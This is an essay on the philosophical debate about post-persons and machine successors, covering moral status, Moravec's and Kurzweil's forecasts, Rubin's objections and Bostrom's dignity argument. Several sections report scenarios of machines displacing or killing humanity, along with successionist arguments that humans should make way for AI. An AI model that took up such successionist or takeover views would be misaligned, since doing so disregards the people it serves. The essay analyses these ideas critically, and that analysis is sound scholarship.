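# Post-persons and machine successors: should humanity welcome being surpassed by what it makes?

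## What is a post-person, and how did the dispute begin?

A post-person is a hypothetical being that counts for more, morally, than a person does. Philosophers disagree over whether such a being is possible and whether anyone should try to make one. The question arose in bioethics around 2009, in arguments about how far people may use biotechnology to improve themselves. In a short commentary, *The perils of post-persons* (2012), the Monash University philosopher Robert Sparrow connected it to an older and more popular literature about machines that will outdo their makers. He found it "a source of genuine wonder" that scientists, futurists and now philosophers could contemplate, or even pursue, their own obsolescence. He complained that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom blithely maintained that our cybernetic creations would soon outclass us, as though one could only celebrate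 the prospect and not fear it.

Sparrow cites one work by each of them. Moravec, a roboticist, wrote *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1998), and Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both books make forecasts, and both writers mostly like what they foresee. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), a journal article defending transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits. The article fits a little oddly with the two books because it is mostly about human beings who modify themselves or their children, a subject that "cybernetic creations" describes rather loosely.

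Sparrow used the futurists only to introduce his topic. He was commenting on Nicholas Agar's article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, which argues that post-persons are possible and that it would be wrong to create them. Sparrow largely agreed, but he thought post-persons were easier to conceive of than Agar allowed and would pose a greater threat.

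### Standing, status and persons

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan's paper *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). In Buchanan's usage, a being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. A dog has moral standing if tormenting it is wrong because of what the dog suffers, and not just because its owner will be upset. Moral status is comparative, so two beings may both have standing while one counts for more. It would be morally wrong to rescue a cat from a burning building and leave a person behind, and Agar's explanation is that the person has the higher status.

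Not everyone uses these terms. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel uses "moral standing" for the comparative notion. He also notes that philosophers commonly describe human beings as having "full moral status", which suggests that no higher status is possible. Anyone who adopts the phrase without thinking has partly prejudged whether something could outrank us.

A person, in this debate, is a being with the capacities that philosophers usually think sufficient for high moral status. Buchanan uses a Kantian account, on which the relevant capacity is practical reason, the ability to act for reasons, answer to others for one's actions, and hold others to account. On a Lockean account, persons are rational, self-conscious beings who know that they have interests lasting over time. Agar mostly assumes the Kantian account but thinks his points also apply to the Lockean one and to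 any other that makes some cognitive capacity essential.

On either account, "person" and "human" mean different things. Infants are human but, as Jeff McMahan (2009) notes in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, neither self-conscious nor autonomous. Sparrow thinks some primates have as good a claim to be persons as many human beings do.

Agar borrows the term "mere person" from Buchanan for someone who meets the criteria for personhood but not for any higher status. The word "mere" is not meant as an insult. All present humans who are persons are mere persons, and if no higher status exists, then every possible person is one too. A post-person would still be a person, owed everything that persons are owed, and would have some further claim.

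"Posthuman" means something quite different from "post-person". Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning one that greatly exceeds the most that any current human could attain without new technology. The capacities he counts are the span of healthy and active life, cognition, and emotion. The definition covers only what a being can do and leaves open what anyone owes it. Somebody who stayed vigorous for five centuries with an ordinary mind would therefore qualify.

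Writers on moral status have not always kept this distinction clear. Agar treats McMahan's term "supra-persons" as another name for post-persons, but McMahan introduces these beings by their psychological capacities, which exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest nonhuman animals. He then asks whether they would have a higher moral status. David DeGrazia takes a similar approach in *Genetic enhancement, post-persons and moral status* (2012), where he describes post-persons as beings so superior to present humans that the name seems apt, and asks what moral status they would have.

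The definition determines which question remains open. Someone who accepts McMahan's definition can be sure that supra-persons are possible and still question whether they have a higher moral status than anyone else. Agar uses "post-persons" in the sense given in Michael Hauskeller's *The moral status of post-persons* (2013), for beings with a higher status than mere persons such as us, so the open question is whether such beings could exist. I would guess that some of the disagreement between DeGrazia, who says that there could be post-persons, and Buchanan, who doubts it, may come from this difference in usage, though neither side makes this argument.

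### The sheep with a human mind

A case lower down the scale makes it easier to understand how a being's moral status could be raised. Agar imagines cybernetic modifications that give a sheep mental powers identical to those of human persons, so that it can reason about what to do and care about what happens to it next year. He holds that it should qualify for the moral protections due to persons. The exact modifications might depend on whether personhood is understood in Kantian or Lockean terms, but either way the sheep would have a stronger entitlement to good treatment and less liability to harmful treatment. Farmers could no longer justify slaughtering it on grounds that would have been sufficient for the unmodified sheep.

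In *The biomedical enhancement of moral status*, an editorial that introduced Agar's article, Russell Powell describes the same procedure with a dog and reports that virtually all parties accept the result. They disagree about the next step, the proposal to do for a person what the engineers did for the sheep.

Agar sets aside the more familiar meaning of "moral enhancement", which is making people behave better. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that humans now have the means to wipe out life on Earth, that traditional moral education is probably not enough to stop them, and that we should therefore look for biological ways to improve people's morals. Boosting empathy or cooperativeness would be an example. If such a treatment worked on a selfish man, he would become kinder and more reliable, but his life would count for no more than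 before in a choice about whom to rescue. Agar calls this enhancing moral dispositions, whereas the sheep example involves enhancing moral status.

Moral conduct and moral status can be connected. For a Kantian, persons are entitled to respect because they can make moral judgements, so giving a sheep that capacity changes both how it can conduct itself and how much it counts. But it doesn't follow that every later improvement in conduct raises its status again. We don't ordinarily think that saints have a stronger right to life than the rest of us.

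### Surpassed, outranked, replaced

Sparrow's complaint combines three claims about successors. His word "outclassed" suggests a forecast that machines or enhanced beings will surpass humans in ability. The article he was discussing concerns the moral claim that some such beings would outrank humans, so that their interests or lives would rightly count for more than ours in a conflict. "Obsolescence", at least when people actively pursue it, suggests a recommendation that humanity should give way to its successors.

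Each step from one of these to another needs its own premise. Those premises are easy to overlook, because a being that far surpasses us seems a natural candidate to outrank us, and a being that outranks us seems to have a stronger claim to the planet.

Bostrom's 2008 paper describes beings who surpass us without outranking us. He asks readers to imagine their own 170th birthday. They feel stronger than ever, have invented new art forms, and talk with their friends in a language that grew out of English, sharing thoughts that unaugmented humans could not think. Such people would be far ahead of anyone now alive, but Bostrom treats their moral status as a separate question and assumes, for the purposes of the paper, that human and posthuman persons have the same status. He is interested in how well a life goes for the person living it, which we already distinguish from moral status in ordinary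 cases. Someone who dies of a painful illness at fifteen, after years of poverty and isolation, has had a worse life than someone with eighty happy and productive years, but we do not conclude that the fifteen-year-old counted for less. Since Bostrom does not argue for equal status in the paper, his example shows only that one can consistently predict that posthumans will surpass us and deny that they would have higher moral status.

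Post-persons could outrank us without replacing us. In his article, Agar supposes an orderly transition to what he calls a mixed society, in which post-persons have higher status but live alongside mere persons and treat them exactly as they deserve. He thinks enough cognitive enhancement would probably produce post-persons, and he concludes that we should avoid producing them. So the belief that post-persons would have higher status can be a reason against making successors at all.

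One can also recommend replacement without believing that an artificial creature would count for more than a human being. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* proposes that humanity bring about its own extinction, without force, once it can design artificial creatures whose lives would be significantly better than human lives. His premise is about well-being, which was also Bostrom's subject.

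Tests of memory, reasoning or healthy lifespan are direct evidence of whether a being surpasses us. They cannot show by themselves that it has higher moral status than we do, because that depends on what gives a being moral status and whether having more of the same capacity raises that status. Even if we settled both questions, we would still have to decide what we owe to beings who do not yet exist and what present humans may reasonably keep for themselves.

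### From *Mind Children* to artificial replacement

Moravec set out the idea of machine successors in *Mind Children* (1988), two decades before Buchanan's paper and ten years before the book that Sparrow cites. The title refers to the intelligent machines that he expected to take over from us. Kurzweil's book and Bostrom's article on dignity both came out in 2005.

Bioethicists in those years worried more about enhanced humans. Ivars Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, quotes George Annas's 2002 prediction that "improved" posthumans would inevitably come to view everyone else as a subspecies suitable for exploitation, slavery or even extermination. Annas plainly thinks such treatment would be wrong. Buchanan identified a "more profound worry", that posthumans might really have a higher moral status. The assumption that all persons are morally equal, which is our usual defence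 against such treatment, would then be false.

Two papers published in 2009 turned this worry into a debate. McMahan's came out in July and quotes the manuscript of Buchanan's, which followed in September. McMahan was writing about human beings with severe cognitive limitations, and he asked how people can hold that nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others while accepting the killing of animals with comparable minds. He used supra-persons, beings whose minds far exceed ours, as a test case. If we would have the same status as supra-persons, that supports the thought that severely limited humans have the same status as we do. If supra-persons would outrank us, that thought becomes harder to defend. Buchanan held that personhood is a threshold, and that everybody past it has the same status however gifted they are. Powell credits him with the first systematic treatment of the question,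 which Buchanan took up again in his book *Beyond Humanity?* (2011).

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* then published two rounds of debate on the subject. DeGrazia's reply to Buchanan opened the 2012 round, and Buchanan, Agar, James Wilson and Thomas Douglas wrote commentaries on it. DeGrazia answered them in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), where he reports that Buchanan remained doubtful.

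Agar's article opened the second round in a 2013 journal issue, with commentaries by Sparrow, Hauskeller, Wasserman, Persson and Douglas. In *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), Persson accepted one of Agar's two main claims and disputed only the one about how bad the consequences would be, while Sparrow thought they would be worse than Agar had said. The exchange is dated to both 2012 and 2013 because the journal put several of the pieces online before the printed issue, including Sparrow's on 5 November 2012 and Agar's response to his critics twelve days later. Agar titled his response *Still afraid of needy post-persons* (2012), using "needy" to describe beings whose needs, once they existed, would take precedence over ours.

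Shiller's article appeared in *Bioethics* in 2017, twelve years after the journal published Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity. The article openly recommends what Sparrow had accused other writers of pursuing.

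## Why did Moravec and Kurzweil expect machines to succeed us, and why did they welcome it?

Sparrow objects to Moravec and Kurzweil's attitude, but much of what they wrote is an argument about what will happen. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec starts from how one generation passes information to the next. For most of the history of life, genes carried nearly all of it. Humans also pass on culture, which they store in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture can change much faster than genes, and inventions such as printing sped it up further.

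So far culture has needed people to keep it going. Moravec observes that machines do more of this work every year, and he expects them eventually to maintain, copy and improve themselves without help. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without people, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He calls this a genetic takeover.

Even if this is right, it shows only that culture could continue without us. Moravec also needs to show that machines will become capable enough to continue it, and that people will then be unable to compete with them.

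### Reptiles, mammals, primates, humans

Moravec's evidence that machines will become capable enough is mostly about computing power. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online excerpt from *Robot*, he estimates that computers' capacity for handling information has grown about ten million times as fast as nervous systems grew during our evolution. By his count, computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s.

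An obvious objection in the 1990s was that decades of this growth had done little for artificial intelligence. Moravec replies that researchers hadn't benefited from it. Between 1960 and 1990 their machines stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), which he rates as the brainpower of an insect. Computers were getting cheaper, but budgets fell just as fast, so researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Once budgets stopped falling, the available power passed 100 MIPS by 1997, and programs began to read text and recognise speech.

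When Moravec (1994) reviewed the field in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, computers could play chess at grandmaster level, but no robot could see and pick up the pieces as well as an average person. He attributed this gap to evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and we do it badly. So he expected robots to acquire the abilities of animals in roughly the order that animals did, and each stage to take about a decade.

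| Years | Computing power (MIPS) | Comparable to | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General-purpose seeing, handling and moving about |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Modelling the world |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

Moravec expected the first robots to follow their programs rigidly and get stuck if a kitchen worktop turned out to be awkwardly small. A second-generation robot would make false starts and then find its own way round the problem. The third generation would rehearse a task in simulation before trying it, and could learn by watching somebody else. If someone told a fourth-generation robot that the bath was running, it would work out that the bath was going to overflow, and would go to turn off the tap. Moravec expected these fourth-generation robots to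 design their own successors.

### From the retina to the brain

The figures in the table depend on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Moravec based this estimate on the retina because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do a similar job.

Moravec's calculation in *Robot* goes as follows. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

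1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying the estimate for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The last multiplication is the shakiest step because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. *Mind Children* had used a different ratio. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. *Robot* gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, so a strict neuron count would yield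 1 trillion operations per second, a hundredth of the estimate by volume.

A hundredfold error would delay the forecast by less than seven years, though, if computing power per dollar doubles every year. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. *Robot* raised the requirement tenfold but still predicted that a $1,000 machine would meet it by about 2030, because the price of computing had fallen faster than Moravec had assumed.

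He did misjudge how much people would spend. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a sufficiently powerful machine in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he hoped for a supercomputer in about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. Neither project happened, and in the mid-1980s he moved to the later dates, which rely on ordinary computers getting cheaper.

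Moravec offers chess as a check on the estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a human brain. He finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the numbers agree. But Moravec has no separate measurement of that fraction, so a brain estimate ten times higher would also have fit if one supposed that Kasparov used a three-hundredth.

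The estimate also covers only hardware. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec concedes is probably too few to simulate a real one. He has in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and people or a learning process must still produce those programs. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argues that AI performance has tended to improve at the same pace as researchers' computers. That is a reason to expect software to follow hardware, but the evidence comes only from progress so far.

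### What becomes of the humans

Moravec's 1994 talk describes the first half of the transition as a comfortable retirement. Robots take over farming and manufacturing, and voters who have lost their jobs tax the robot companies to pay themselves a pension. The retirement age falls "towards birth". By about 2050, fully automated companies compete to please human customers. Only humans can vote, and the companies have laws built into their software so that they don't want to cheat.

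In Moravec's scenario, anyone who wants to become a robot, or to grow far beyond the human range, must give up their legal standing as a human, their pension and their right to live on Earth. In return, they receive a severance payment and complete freedom in space, where they meet the abandoned research divisions of bankrupt companies. Moravec calls both kinds of being "Exes", and nobody taxes or governs them.

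Exes can redesign themselves repeatedly, and they compete, so each has to keep up with its neighbours. If one falls behind, others are likely to take its matter, energy and useful thoughts for their own purposes. Moravec adds that this may be the routine fate of humans who linger too long on Earth before joining the Exes. In a magazine profile, which survives in excerpts as Elon University's *Superhumanism*, he imagines a sphere of machine activity that expands towards Earth and transforms matter as it comes. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he comments.

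Humans therefore keep their position on Earth for as long as their laws control the machines, and they lose it because of what develops where those laws have no force. This makes the outcome less inevitable than the talk of evolution suggests, because it depends on a decision to allow unlimited machines in the solar system. Moravec himself recommends that decision as a good compromise.

### Kurzweil and the law of accelerating returns

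Kurzweil (2001) reaches similar conclusions from a more general theory. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argues that any evolutionary process speeds up because each stage produces methods that are used to make the next. For instance, people used simple computers to design better ones. Success also attracts money, which makes the growth rate itself increase. When one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. Moore's law describes the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, and Kurzweil counts such chips as only the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

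Kurzweil thinks the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so he claims the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. We can reproduce his figure by treating each decade as if it ran throughout at the speed it reaches by its end. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The arithmetic is fine, but it is hard to know what a "year of progress" measures. His charts of accelerating history plot the gaps between milestones such as the origin of life, the invention of writing and the personal computer, and somebody had to choose those milestones. Kurzweil answers that fifteen different lists show the same acceleration. But all the lists were compiled by people living at the recent end of the chart, who remember more of what happened recently.

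Kurzweil bases his forecast for AI on a narrower trend, the falling price of computing. In the questions and answers that accompanied *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates the brain's capacity at 10 quadrillion calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure in *Robot*, and expects that much computing to cost about $1,000 by 2020. For the software, he relies on brain scanning, which he expects to yield working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. He expects computers to then pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that nobody could tell them from a human in a text conversation.

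The second date, 2045, marks the Singularity, a period when technical change becomes so fast that unenhanced people cannot follow it. Kurzweil picks that year because the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, finds it unclear why this should be the threshold. If machines matched human minds around 2030, the disruption might well come then.

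In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs by how information is stored. In the first epoch it is stored in atoms, and in the next three in DNA, brains and technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation until it has saturated the universe. Kurzweil calls this the universe waking up. How long saturation takes depends on whether the speed of light is an absolute limit, and he hopes, rather speculatively, that it isn't.

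In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates and declares the Singularity on schedule. The growth in computing power has continued, but more slowly than he first claimed. After inflation, a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the earlier book came out. In that book, he wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, which would have meant a factor of roughly 260,000 over eighteen years. The newer book gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, which fits the 11,200-fold increase.

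### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil differs from Moravec chiefly in expecting the successors to be people who have absorbed the machines. He predicts that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect neurons to computers, and that in the 2030s the upper layers of the cortex will connect to the cloud. AI would then be part of us, so we would not have to fear it as a competitor. He writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". He thinks our species is human because it keeps trying to go beyond its limits, so people who extended their minds a millionfold would still be human.

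Moravec and Kurzweil differ less than they seem to, because Moravec's people can convert themselves into robots too. In the summary of his 1994 talk, whether humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new depends on the reader's point of view. And in Kurzweil's merger, almost all the thinking would happen in the machine. He points out that biological intelligence has a fixed capacity while the machine part keeps doubling, so by the time people's brains are connected to the cloud, the machine part should have thousands of times the capacity of the biological one. By 2045 the whole mind would have grown by a factor of many millions. Calling the result an enlarged human being assumes that the small original part still makes it the same person. Whether it does is part of the wider question of whether anyone could survive as a pattern in a computer.

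In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology, which the merger requires, to mature during the 2020s, about when machines would reach human level. In his 2024 book, nanotechnology is still maturing in the 2030s, but the date for human-level AI is still 2029. If the machines arrive well before people can merge with them, people would spend the interval in a future closer to Moravec's than to Kurzweil's.

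Some people may not want to merge. Kurzweil's book includes an imaginary conversation in which a woman from 2004 asks an artificial mind from 2048 what happens if she stays as she is. The mind promises to be devoted to her anyway. Kurzweil thinks superhuman minds will look after unenhanced humans out of reverence for their origins, using only a trivial fraction of their powers. This is only a hope, and the *NZ Herald* later reported his admission that we can't anticipate what something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain will do.

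### If the dates are right

Kurzweil's date for human-level machines is 2029, three years from now. Moravec predicted robots with human abilities in the 2030s, although in *Rise of the Robots* he has robot brains only starting to rival human intelligence by 2050. Even if both men are right about the timing, that will not show the outcome to be good, just as correctly predicting the peak of an epidemic gives nobody a reason to look forward to it.

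### What there is to look forward to

Both men give reasons for welcoming the outcome that do not depend on the dates. Kurzweil's are mainly about what people stand to gain. He says that bodies are frail and need tedious maintenance, that brains are slow, and that much of human thought is "derivative, petty, and circumscribed". After the Singularity, people could live as long as they wanted and think thoughts they can't have now. Anyone who has watched a parent die, or failed to understand something they badly wanted to understand, can see the attraction.

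Moravec also dislikes biological limits. He observes in the profile that we have Stone Age brains, suited to villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, and that we now live among millions of strangers. But the reason most closely tied to his theory is the survival of culture. When a person dies, their genes usually live on in children and other relatives, while much of what they learned is lost. *Mind Children* presents this as an unfair division between the genetic and cultural halves of our inheritance. Machines that could hold and extend what people had learned would prevent that loss.

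These are different kinds of reason. A longer life benefits the person who lives it, so it gives people a motive to make machines only if those people will join them. The survival of culture might be worth something even if every human being were gone, but anyone who values it in that way has to accept that it does nothing for the people who lose their place. Moravec's readers could easily come away thinking that the two benefits go together.

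A further reason concerns the universe much more than people. Moravec looks forward to "coarse physical nature" being converted into purposeful thought, and Kurzweil hopes for the same change in "dumb" matter. Both treat a galaxy full of thinking as plainly better than one full of rocks. That may be true if the thinking belongs to beings who are glad to exist, but neither the amount of computation nor the intelligence behind it guarantees this. Later successionists, who hold that humanity should let artificial minds inherit the future, have had to say much more about what would make such minds valuable.

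Sparrow's word "blithely" is a little unfair to Kurzweil, whose 2005 book has a chapter on the dangers of the technologies he recommends. In his 2024 book, he warns that if we fail to meet the challenges these technologies bring, "our very survival is in question". Moravec's cheerfulness is stranger, because he also predicts that humanity may not last.

### Rubin's objection

Charles Rubin criticized this cheerfulness in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a 2003 essay in *The New Atlantis*. He calls Moravec, Kurzweil and their allies "extinctionists", and he is most struck that they advocate the end of humanity as well as predicting it. He is willing to set aside doubts about whether the technology will work in order to ask why anyone should want it to.

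Rubin finds one answer in their writings, that evolution requires it, or that if "we" don't build the machines then "they" will. He replies that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges us to commit suicide. This seems right. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself in the prevailing conditions, and Moravec's own future includes parasites that flourish by that standard. If the outcome were unavoidable, that would be a reason to prepare for it, as people prepare for old age, but we don't usually conclude that old age is good because it is unavoidable.

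However, Moravec doesn't consistently rely on inevitability. At the end of *Mind Children* he writes that we have acquired partial sight and can, if we choose, guide the evolution that produced us, and he recommends guiding it towards still better vision. If we have a choice, he needs a reason for preferring intelligence to the other things people value, and Rubin points out that humanity is more than intelligence.

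Rubin argues mainly that the machine future sounds attractive because its advocates say "we" will be software and "we" will be immortal, and he doubts that any of us would be there to enjoy it. A robot that had begun as a person would think far faster, forget nothing and want different things. It might be related to that person roughly as an adult is to the baby they can't remember being. He quotes Moravec's admission that even immortals will have to "die bit by bit" to keep up with their competitors, until their old memories and interests end up in an archive at best. Moravec even says that the main benefit of transferring one's mind is to soothe human sentiment for a while. If so, escape from death is a poor reason for wanting the machines.

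The same break in continuity affects judgements of value. Rubin compares us to the lemur-like animal from which we descend, which could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified in a modern city. He argues that what looks good to us about a world of robots may likewise have nothing to do with what the robots will regard as good, so it remains an open question whether their world would be better than ours.

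Someone who favours successors could turn the comparison round. Few of us think it would have been better if evolution had stopped at the lemur, even though the lemur would have hated what came next. They could say our own discomfort is no better as evidence against machine successors. But we are judging the lemur's case afterwards, as its successors and by our own standards. It would be odd to expect the lemur to act on those standards in advance, and Moravec and Kurzweil are asking something similar of us.

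Rubin has less to offer on whether human culture would persist. He notes that traces of our reptilian ancestors survive in the human brain because evolution builds new parts on top of old ones. Beings who design themselves can discard whatever they like, and his opponents' many complaints about human nature give them reasons to do so. Moravec had already replied in his 1994 talk that Exes can't foresee the results of changing their basic principles, so they will tend to keep the ones that have long worked, and that long-lived beings with good memories will gain from a reputation for decency. He thinks that former humans will probably remain "humanly decent". But he also expects these principles to change gradually under selection, with nobody directing the change. After enough selection, the surviving principles would be those that helped Exes deal with one another, and humans' good opinion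 would not matter.

### Children of the mind

Moravec's case relies heavily on comparing the machines to children. In a passage from *Robot* that Kurzweil quotes, Moravec writes that the machines will "share our goals and values" and be "children of our minds". In the magazine profile, he says that they will no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them.

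The comparison with children is a good answer to envy. Parents commonly hope their children will be cleverer and healthier than they were, and nobody thinks a mother loses anything when her daughter becomes the better mathematician. If machines turned out to be better mathematicians than all of us, that alone would be no reason to resent them. It needn't matter much that they don't share our genes, either. Adopted children are fully their parents' children, and their parents pass on to them a language, a way of life and much of what they care about.

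But a human baby is born with a capacity for affection, fear and boredom much like its parents' own, and upbringing builds on that. A machine has only what its makers succeed in giving it, so calling machines our "children" assumes that the makers will have succeeded in giving them our goals. Rubin raises the problem in terms of evolution, asking why, if our moral restraints suit our particular biological nature, the machines wouldn't see an outdated competitor more as "prey" than as a "parent".

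Moravec himself doesn't treat the machines as children while they remain on Earth. In his 1994 talk, he recommends keeping even very superior thinking machines in "disenfranchised bondage", and he expects few qualms about it because engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role. A parent who raised a child to enjoy servitude would seriously wrong the child. If the machines are only equipment, the arrangement is not wrong, but then it is hard to see why we should be proud to leave them the solar system.

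The comparison between machines and children fails most clearly over displacement. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and their children do not usually cause it. When one human generation replaces another, there are still people who can have children. In Moravec's future, machines may kill the last humans for their matter, and no new generation of people follows. By the dates he gives, many of the people displaced would be our human children and grandchildren, and loving one child does not give a parent a reason to let it take everything from the others.

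## Does Bostrom welcome successors or warn against them?

Moravec thought machines might well wipe out humanity, and he recommended giving them the solar system anyway. Sparrow names Bostrom alongside him, citing *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. Bostrom wrote that article to defend transhumanism against "bioconservatives" such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who oppose using technology to change human nature and often want broad bans. The article doesn't predict that posthumans will replace humans or say that they should.

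### Two fears about posthumans

Kass feared that enhancement would degrade the people who underwent it. He expected the conquest of human nature to end in shallow contentment, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that Huxley's characters aren't posthuman. They have normal lifespans, and the state has deliberately stunted most of them, so they are less capable than we are. He takes the novel as a reason to keep governments from controlling reproduction.

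Sparrow's worry is closer to a second fear, that posthumans and ordinary humans would try to enslave or slaughter each other. Bostrom answers that modern societies already contain people of very unequal abilities, and that laws protect the weaker ones without requiring everyone to be equal in ability. He also expects enhanced people to differ from one another by degrees, so they would not form a separate camp. He points out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest tenth but do not.

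Bostrom's answer is too quick. Height gives people very little power over one another, and short people have the same votes and weapons as everyone else, as well as tall relatives. But a group that could outthink everyone else might end up running the institutions meant to restrain it. His answer works for moderate enhancements, but this is the part of the article that "blithely" describes best, if it describes any of it.

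Bostrom does go on to consider a being so capable that it could take over the planet by itself. He thinks superintelligent machines might raise this concern "perhaps in a few decades". He argues that anyone who wanted to create such a being would have to ensure that it was humane, and that a programmer should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternative. This is the only place where the article discusses the "cybernetic creations" that Sparrow had in mind, and Bostrom treats them as a danger and doesn't expect them soon.

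### Dignity for both

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "dignity". The first is a kind of moral status, in particular an inalienable right to a basic level of respect. The second is excellence or nobility, which people have to very different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both.

Fukuyama feared that if we stopped treating dignity as unique to humans, some humans would lose theirs. Bostrom replies that there isn't a fixed quantity of moral recognition. Western societies came to recognise the full moral status of men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else. He thinks we could do the same for posthumans, whether they are made of "flesh or silicon", and he calls human and posthuman dignity "compatible and complementary".

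The history supports him against Fukuyama, but everyone in Bostrom's examples joined as an equal. If a newcomer counted for more than the existing members, those members could keep every right they had and still lose out whenever their interests conflicted with the newcomer's. Two beings can share a basic right to respect while one has further claims. Buchanan raised this possibility four years later, and Bostrom doesn't address it in his article. He says that posthumans might surpass all of us in moral excellence, but that alone wouldn't give them a higher status, just as saints don't have a higher status than other people.

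*Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"*, an early response in the magazine First Things, read Bostrom's article much as Sparrow later would, as arguing that we need not fear the posthuman future if we all agree that every form of posthumanity has equal dignity. That reading leaves out the duties he places on the makers of superintelligence. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects more specifically to his use of the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who tried to describe dignity as people experience it. According to the commentary, Bostrom ignores passages in which Kolnai warns against the sort of world Bostrom imagines. If so, Bostrom needs reasons other than Kolnai's account for thinking that posthuman lives would be dignified.

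### The case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom gives his positive case in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He considers only whether a posthuman life could be very good, and whether it could be good for one of us to come to have such a life. He sets aside whether the change is feasible, what it would risk and what it would do to society, including any conflict between humans and posthumans, though he says these things matter to what we should do overall.

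Bostrom takes the three capacities in his definition of a posthuman one at a time. On health, he argues that most people already want more of it than they admit. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. When asked later in the survey whether reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up smoking, alcohol and stress, 64% said yes. Bostrom suspects that the second question felt more like a real choice. He also cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% of them would not accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve.

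These patients know better than the young whether life at ninety is worth living. Their answers aren't direct evidence about life at three hundred, but it is hard to name an age at which a healthy person who enjoys life ought to start preferring death.

His argument about cognition is similar. People with a gift for music seem to be at least as keen to improve as people without one, so further improvement seems to remain valuable as ability rises. It would be a strange coincidence if every improvement up to the level of the best living musician were worthwhile and none beyond that were. Bostrom admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and that people may have become good at music because they were already keen on it. On emotion, he compares us to children who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. There may be feelings we would value just as highly if our brains could produce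 them.

Bostrom also imagines a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. Its members have never seen the land outside, but there is so much of it that some is probably valuable. Similarly, the range of possible posthuman lives is much larger than the human range, so some of those lives are probably valuable too. The larger range also includes worse lives, and he says plainly that some would be wretched. The argument gives us something to aim for but doesn't show how likely we are to get it.

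Even if posthuman lives can be very good, an existing person might not benefit from becoming posthuman. Suppose Joseph Haydn had a better life than Joe Bloggs. Turning Bloggs into Haydn would do Bloggs no good if it wiped out his memories, goals and personality, because he would be gone. Bostrom argues that enhancement needn't erase the person. Someone could choose each step freely and change slowly, adding new abilities to the old ones and keeping their memories, friends and most of what they care about. Each of us has already changed at least as much by growing up, and we think it a misfortune when a child doesn't grow up.

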